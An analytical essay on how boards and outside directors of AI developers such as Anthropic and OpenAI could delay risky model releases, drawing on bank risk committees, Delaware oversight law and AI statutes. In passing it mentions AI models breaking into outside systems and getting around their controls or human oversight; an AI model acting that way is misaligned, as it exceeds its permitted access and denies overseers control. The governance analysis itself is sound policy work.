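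A company's safety commitments can also weaken gradually, without a revolt. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article, describes how Anthropic loosened its commitment to pause development in stages, each at a higher valuation. In October 2024 the company replaced some numerical thresholds in its safety policy with more qualitative ones, and SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. SaferAI cut the score again a year later, to 1.7. Anthropic revised the policy again in February 2026, the same month it raised $30 billion.

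The timing proves little, because the company's valuation was rising, so any change would have come at a higher valuation. Some early thresholds may also have been poor measures of danger. This was also not a test of the finished trust, which did not elect a majority of the directors until April 2026. Still, the drift argument predicts this pattern, and the best evidence against that argument is Anthropic's decision to delay training in November.

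### Harms that leave no record

Guo and Wang could study injuries because employers log them. The worst outcomes of an AI release have no such record, which is a problem for directors as well as researchers. Suppose a director approves 20 releases, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster. The chance of no disaster is 0.999²⁰, or about 98%, so the director would almost certainly keep a good reputation. A director who insisted on delaying all 20 would have to explain the lost revenue without being able to show that the delays had prevented a disaster.

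Fama and Jensen argue that directors monitor well to protect their reputations. This argument fails for rare disasters because other companies that might appoint them can see the revenue lost by delaying a release, but not whether the delay prevented an accident.

A company can count smaller AI incidents, such as models breaking into outside systems or getting around their controls, compare them across models and put a target in the chief executive's contract. Evidence from ordinary companies carries over best to these incidents, because directors there acted on problems that somebody had already measured. Fewer small incidents may not mean a smaller chance of a disaster, as the Deepwater Horizon explosion showed for oil rigs.

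### Directors who serve somebody else

All of this concerns boards that answer to shareholders. A charter, trust or nonprofit can change whom the directors serve, and the last column of the table shows what the board in the example would then decide. A board that serves the public makes the most difference when the company would bear only 5% of the harm, a case where ordinary independence has no effect. OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' returns on safety decisions, and Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake.

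Hardly anyone has tried this arrangement, which the trust's own lawyers called "a kind of modest experiment". Few public benefit corporations have listed shares, and according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), those few, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are much smaller than the AI developers.

Companies controlled by charitable foundations have a longer record, especially in Europe. Research summarised in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* finds them relatively profitable, and suggests that keeping the foundation's directors separate from the company's managers helps protect the mission. OpenAI, by contrast, has overlapping boards. But Fried and Reiter argue that the best-known examples never faced a serious conflict between mission and profit. The mission of the foundation behind the drug company Novo Nordisk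 fits well with selling medicines, and Bosch and Patagonia have no outside investors.

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies where people who chose their own successors could override investors to pursue a mission sharply at odds with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. For about twenty years the two sides settled their disagreements privately. In July 2021 the board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, and its chief executive resigned.

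The independent directors also failed to achieve their own goal, because in 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company what it needed to keep selling the ice cream there permanently. Fried and Reiter conclude that such directors may do too much as well as too little, and can harm both investors and the mission. They say the same of OpenAI's board in 2023, because Altman returned, most of the directors left, and safety-minded researchers later departed to start rival companies. Fried told Fortune (2026) in June that the directors who cared about safety were all gone and that overall safety seemed to have suffered.

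Fried and Reiter have found a real risk, but three cases can't show how common it is. Fried has also been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss. Their account of OpenAI is uncertain because the researchers might have left anyway. D'Angelo, one of the outsiders who voted to dismiss Altman, stayed on the board, and the safety committee has since delayed two models. Ben & Jerry's is also an imperfect comparison, because its directors wanted to end sales permanently in one place, whereas an AI developer's board that delays a model usually only needs to gain time.

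Anthropic's "failsafe", which Fried and Reiter call a kill switch, is meant to reduce this risk by letting a large enough supermajority of shareholders change or end the trust. It also limits how much profit the trustees can give up. In the 5% case, shareholders lose 100 in profit from a delay and avoid 50 of harm, for a net loss of 50. If they would end the trust over any net loss above 60, the trustees could support this delay, but not one that cost 250 in profit. The trust's lawyers wrote that the required supermajority would grow over time, which would let the trustees give up more profit.

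Lawsuits would push the trustees in the same direction. The trust agreement lets the company and groups of long-standing shareholders enforce its terms, but members of the public cannot. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that shareholders might sue trustees who cost them money but would be unlikely to sue trustees who allowed a dangerous, profitable strategy.

Even directors who sincerely serve the public may not delay a model, because they may believe the public needs it soon. If the model would help doctors find new treatments, delaying it also means a loss to the public, *G*. A board that serves the public then delays only if *H* > *F* + *G*, so in the example it would release the model if it put *G* at 900 or more. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press (carried by ABC News) that people in Silicon Valley "really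 think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity". Kevin Frazier says in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that choosing five trustees for such decisions is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

Money can also influence those beliefs. *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters*, an article by scholars in Bloomberg Government, describes Anthropic as existing mainly to pursue a social mission and OpenAI as existing mainly to earn income for a charity to spend. That description understates the OpenAI safety committee's power to halt a release. But the foundation that owns 26% of OpenAI can fund more good causes when the company earns more, so its directors have a charitable as well as a commercial reason to favour revenue.

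Some legal scholars conclude that the decision should not rest with companies. In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, which discusses the events at OpenAI, Tallarita (2023) argued that even creative governance "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks" (reported in Board Agenda, 2023). If AI became uncontrollable, he argued, it would be too late for a safety-minded board to shut it down. He allowed that good governance could help during a transition, before governments act. The example of the two companies supports his long-term argument, because a law can make both of them wait, which neither board can do.

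## Which powers and duties would let outside directors hold back a release?

The closest precedent for a safety committee at an AI developer is a bank's risk committee. When a large bank fails, its shareholders bear only part of the losses, so they may prefer more risk than the public would. Since 2010, American law has required large banks to have a board risk committee. The best evidence suggests that this requirement did not make banks safer, and the details of the rule help explain why.

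### Bank risk committees

After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required listed banks with at least $10 billion of assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to appoint a chief risk officer as well. In *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues compared banks that had to add a committee or officer with banks that already had one, the same kind of causal test used in the studies of the 2003 listing rules. They also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it. Neither method showed that the committees or officers reduced risk.

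Their summary, the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), covers 120 versions of the test and several measures of risk, including share-price swings and bad loans. Risk fell significantly in 3% of the versions, about what chance would produce, and rose significantly in 14%. The rises are weak evidence of harm because all 120 versions reuse the same few banks.

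Another analysis, using the Act as an instrumental variable, found instead that risk committees reduced bank risk. That result is doubtful because the Act also changed many other things.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured the strength of a bank's whole risk-management function with an index that reflects, for example, whether the chief risk officer is among the bank's best-paid executives. Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it, a smaller chance of extreme losses and better share returns. This correlation may not be causal, since a cautious bank may both pay its risk officer well and avoid bad loans. The two results are compatible, because a law can make a bank appoint a risk officer but can't easily make the chief executive listen.

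Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021), in *Why do bank boards have risk committees?*, argue that a good committee makes sure the bank takes the risks it means to take, which need not reduce risk. Directors who trust the bank's figures may be comfortable taking more. A safety committee at an AI developer could have the same effect if better testing reassured directors enough to approve a model they would otherwise have questioned.

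Wishnick, in *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime*, blames the Federal Reserve, which supervises these banks, for how it wrote the rules. Congress wanted the risk committees to protect the financial system, but most of the rules concern procedure, such as which policies to review and which reports to receive. Ten of the 16 largest banks' committee charters mention neither the bank's safety and soundness nor financial stability.

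Silicon Valley Bank had a risk committee when it failed in 2023, but the committee had tolerated breaches of internal limits and approved transactions that left the bank more exposed to rising interest rates. The failure cost the federal deposit-insurance fund $16.1 billion. A committee with a written duty to protect the public might have behaved differently, although nobody can tell that from 16 charters. OpenAI's directors already have such a duty on safety decisions.

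### Who chooses the members

There is causal evidence that keeping the chief executive out of the selection of directors makes boards stricter. Guo and Masulis found that companies forced to do this by the 2003 listing rules dismissed chief executives more readily for poor performance. The change also costs little, but it makes directors independent only of management. Wishnick points out that the Federal Reserve largely copied its definition of independence from the SEC and the stock exchanges, so a bank's risk committee can be fully independent under that definition and still want the risks that shareholders want.

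Someone other than shareholders could choose the directors. After the government rescued the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, their regulator appointed the boards. The law professor Saule Omarova has proposed giving public servants seats on bank risk committees. There is no causal evidence that either arrangement would make companies safer, and government appointees could bring political pressure into decisions about releases.

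Expertise also has a drawback. Dodd-Frank requires at least one committee member with experience managing risk at a large, complex firm, and the Federal Reserve generally requires that experience to come from finance. Wishnick worries that such people bring a professional culture that puts shareholders first. Someone who has spent a career at AI developers can find gaps in a technical evaluation, but may also share the industry's view of which dangers are acceptable.

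### Approval before release

In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. On that description, a model is released unless the committee acts, although the later, unpublished contract on the committee's approval right may have changed this.

A company could instead forbid any release until the committee has approved it in a recorded vote. The table shows when this would matter for a committee of five.

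| What the committee does | Release unless a majority objects | Release only if a majority approves |
|---|---|---|
| Three vote for release, two against | Released | Released |
| Two for, two against, one absent | Released | Held back |
| It has not met | Released | Held back |
| Two for, three against | Held back | Held back |

Requiring approval also shifts work from directors to executives, who must produce evidence early enough to persuade the directors. Without that requirement, a release goes ahead unless directors notice a problem and call a vote, perhaps days before launch.

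The evidence for requiring a vote is indirect. In the minutes of Israeli boards that Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach read, directors almost always agreed with the chief executive, so a compulsory vote could become a formality. But one of those boards had no influence over a major strategic partnership because nobody brought it to a vote. The committee also needs an option between approving and blocking a release. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's committee can require measures that reduce a model's risks, so it can approve a release on conditions.

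The main drawback of a vote is that it can delay safety improvements as well as new models. If a model already in use has a dangerous flaw, waiting a week for directors to approve the repair would be worse than having no committee. Exempting updates that only tighten safeguards would deal with this, as long as executives had to report each use of the exemption.

OpenAI has introduced stronger individual vetoes at an earlier stage, when it trains a model. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), the company called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. According to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, another employee must then write a dissenting report looking for weaknesses in the argument. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can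 stop the run. The Safety and Security Committee gets access to the documents, but the reported vetoes belong to executives.

Directors would block releases much more often if each had a veto than if blocking took a majority vote. Suppose each of three directors independently has a 20% chance of objecting to a release. At least one would object 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of the time, while two or more would object only about 10% of the time. Individual vetoes would therefore stop more dangerous models, but also more harmless ones. A company could limit the delay to harmless models by letting one director delay a release for two weeks and requiring a majority to delay it for longer.

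### The committee's own staff

Part-time directors can't test a model themselves. Sarbanes-Oxley lets audit committees hire advisers at the company's expense, and a safety committee could have the same right. It could also employ a few engineers with access to unreleased models, set their pay and decide whether to dismiss them. Staff on loan from management are less secure, because executives can reorganise them, as OpenAI did with its preparedness work in July 2026.

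The best evidence for this is the correlation Ellul and Yerramilli found between strong risk functions and safer banks. Balasubramanyan and colleagues' causal result suggests that filling a post to satisfy a rule may achieve nothing. The difference may depend on whether the staff have any authority, which neither study isolates.

A leading developer could easily afford the engineers. Twenty of them at an assumed $2 million each would cost $40 million a year, or 0.2% of the $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chipmaker Cerebras. It would be harder to find people who are good enough to challenge the company's researchers and willing to stop building models. They would also need to rotate, because knowledge of how these systems work goes out of date quickly, but someone who hopes to return to the company's research teams has a reason not to annoy those teams.

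### A protected channel from safety staff

Blue Bell Creameries, a large American ice-cream maker, shows what can happen when staff have no way to report problems to directors. Government inspectors found food-safety problems at its plants from 2009 to 2013. According to Foley & Lardner's *Expansive Interpretation of Caremark Creates Challenges for Private Company Boards*, the chief executive and the head of operations did not respond adequately, and the information never reached the board. In 2015 listeria, a dangerous bacterium, contaminated the company's ice cream, and three people died.

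With a protected channel, safety staff could write to the committee's chair without their managers' knowledge, and the company would not be allowed to punish them for it. The channel would also need clear limits. After OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak and colleagues wrote a letter asking the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Similarly clear rules would also help people who want to contact a director.

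The evidence on reporting concerns directly to directors comes from individual cases. OpenAI's directors learned of their chief executive's conduct from some of his colleagues in 2023, while General Motors' directors did not learn of the faulty ignition switch in time. Neither case can show how often a reporting channel would change a decision. Such a channel would also carry personal grievances and mistaken alarms, which is another reason for the committee to have staff who can check the reports.

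### Terms, pay and published votes

Directors who hope for reappointment have a reason to go along with management. Jiang and colleagues found that independent directors in China objected less often in their first term than did those in their second, who could not be reappointed. Second-term directors also have more experience, which may explain part of the gap, so this evidence is weaker than a test based on a rule change.

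A single fixed term, with removal only for misconduct, would take away that incentive. If five members served five-year terms and one term ended each year, someone who wanted to replace a majority would have to wait between two and three years for three terms to end. That is long enough to protect a decision about one model, but a company could also be unable to remove a careless or unreasonable director for years.

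Paying directors in shares can discourage them from delaying a release, even if their terms are secure. Wishnick found that the largest banks paid members of their risk committees in the same mix of cash and shares as other directors. In 2023 JPMorgan Chase gave each director $100,000 in cash and $250,000 in stock, and members of the risk committee got another $15,000. An AI company could pay its safety committee only in cash, so that members would lose nothing if a delay hurt the share price, but they would then care less about whether the delay was worth it.

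Publishing votes would let outsiders see whether the committee ever disagrees with management, which would meet Christiano's standard of judging developers by what outsiders can verify. In China, where companies must disclose independent directors' objections, shares fell by at least 2% around the announcement. A 2% fall at a company worth $1 trillion would cost shareholders $20 billion, which gives executives a strong reason to satisfy directors before the vote and directors a strong reason not to object. Publishing after a few months, with commercial and security details removed, would weaken both effects, but it would also come too late to warn anyone before the model went on sale.

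### The duty of oversight in Delaware

The law already gives directors some reason to ask about safety. Delaware courts recognise a duty of oversight, known as the Caremark duty after a 1996 case. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for informing them of the company's central risks, or if they knowingly ignore that system's warnings.

The ice-cream case made this duty more demanding. After the outbreak, Blue Bell recalled all its products, temporarily closed its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers (*Marchand v. Barnhill*, Delaware Supreme Court, 2019). A shareholder sued the directors, and a lower court dismissed the claim. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the dismissal, according to Atkins and Lockwood's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell's managers had reported to the board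 on operations but decided for themselves whether to include food safety. A summary on the legal news site JD Supra says the court held that leaving this to managers' discretion is not enough when a risk is "essential and mission critical".

Two years later the same argument worked against Boeing's directors. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing everyone on board. In the Delaware Court of Chancery case *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for overseeing aircraft safety, and that the audit committee never mentioned "safety" in connection with the 737 MAX from its development until regulators grounded it. A former director had said that the board lacked "any tools to oversee" safety. The judge let the claim against the directors go ahead, and they agreed to a $237.5 million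 settlement, JD Supra reported.

Both rulings decided only that the shareholders had alleged enough to continue, not that the directors were liable. The Boeing judge called even that standard "extremely difficult" to meet. According to *Three Lessons From Three Years* (2023), about 44% of oversight claims survived in the 14 months after the Blue Bell decision, but only one of the next 12 did. Part of the drop may have come from boards learning to set up better systems. Shiman (2025), in *Oversizing Caremark*, studied every Delaware oversight case and concluded that the doctrine has changed what boards do far more often than it has made anyone liable.

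Boeing itself later benefited from this when the Court of Chancery, in 2026, dismissed a new suit over a panel that blew out of one of its jets in 2024. According to Cooley's *Delaware Chancery Reaffirms Challenges In Pleading a Caremark Case*, the decision shows that a documented, good-faith oversight system is a powerful defence. The duty therefore gives directors of an AI company good reason to create a safety committee, demand reports and keep minutes, but little reason to refuse a release. Directors who read an alarming report, discuss it carefully and approve the model have probably met their obligation.

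Shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company and not to the people it hurt. Courts are also much less receptive to these suits when the company broke no law. *Three Lessons From Three Years* reports that claims over a business risk usually fail, and cites a dismissed suit against a software company's directors as an example. An AI model that does great damage without breaking any rule might count as a business risk.

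Regulators could penalise directors directly. The Federal Reserve can act against individual members of a bank's risk committee, but Wishnick found that it took no enforcement action over the failures at Silicon Valley Bank. He favours considering such actions but accepts that they could make good directors harder to recruit. That worry is reasonable, since more Chinese directors resigned after a law raised their liability.

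### What AI laws ask of boards

The main AI rules cover governance in general terms, and none of the three adopted so far requires an independent director or a board vote on a release.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closest. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter commits them to assign responsibility for overseeing the most serious risks, which they can give to a board committee or another suitably independent body. They must also provide enough staff, money and information. A committee that only receives reports could satisfy these commitments.

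California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework and describe the internal governance that puts it into practice. They must also give safety staff an anonymous way to report catastrophic dangers. At least every quarter, they must share these reports and the company's responses with officers and directors, though they need not share a report with anyone it accuses. These rules set a legal minimum for a protected channel, but a report could reach directors nearly three months after an employee made it, and the model might already have been released.

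New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, will require a similar framework and prompt reports of safety incidents. The main bills in Congress, none of which is law, would give the federal government, rather than directors, the power to block dangerous models.

SB 53 could still strengthen a committee indirectly, because California can penalise a developer that breaks its own published framework. If the framework required the committee's recorded approval before any model release, releasing a model without it would break the law. Shareholders would also have a stronger oversight claim, because the directors would have failed to prevent lawbreaking, not merely misjudged a risk. The company could later rewrite the framework, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons.

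OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to internal models only in some cases, for the risk that they get around human oversight. A promise of committee approval in the framework might therefore not cover an experiment like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

### Objections to a stronger committee

The most obvious drawback is delay, because a company that waits may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. The committee can avoid much of the delay if its staff follow the tests as they happen, so that the vote adds days rather than weeks. Some delay is unavoidable if the committee is to affect timing at all.

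Executives may also fear leaks, because more people would see unreleased models and staff might use a protected channel to pass on trade secrets. OpenAI said it dismissed Korbak and his colleagues over their handling of sensitive information. But a confidential route to directors, with written rules, is probably safer for the company than leaving worried employees to choose between staying silent and going to a journalist. Published votes are harder to reconcile with secrecy, because rivals could learn that a model is in trouble even from a refusal published without reasons.

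A famous expert can make a weak committee look strong. Christiano wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, but the public may still treat it as an endorsement. An expert with one vote, no staff and a duty of confidentiality can do little about a bad decision except resign. The remedies are the ones that would restrict management most: a veto or a power to delay, engineers who work for the committee, and a right to publish a dissent. These powers would at least make it easier to judge an expert who never used them.

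The hardest objection is the lack of accountability to owners. If neither managers nor shareholders can remove the committee's members, nobody can quickly correct a committee that misuses its power. Fried and Reiter's account of Ben & Jerry's shows that independent directors can harm both investors and their own cause. A company could limit the damage by letting the committee delay releases only for safety reasons and making each delay expire after, say, 60 days unless members vote to renew it and give written reasons. A court or a state attorney general could have the power to remove members for misconduct.

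Even with those limits, six delays of 60 days would hold a model back for nearly a year. Shareholders could reasonably demand a lower price for shares in a company that accepted this risk. The counterargument, from Wishnick's work on banks, is that when owners keep the profits from a gamble and the public pays for much of the loss, making directors more accountable to owners can make the gamble more likely.
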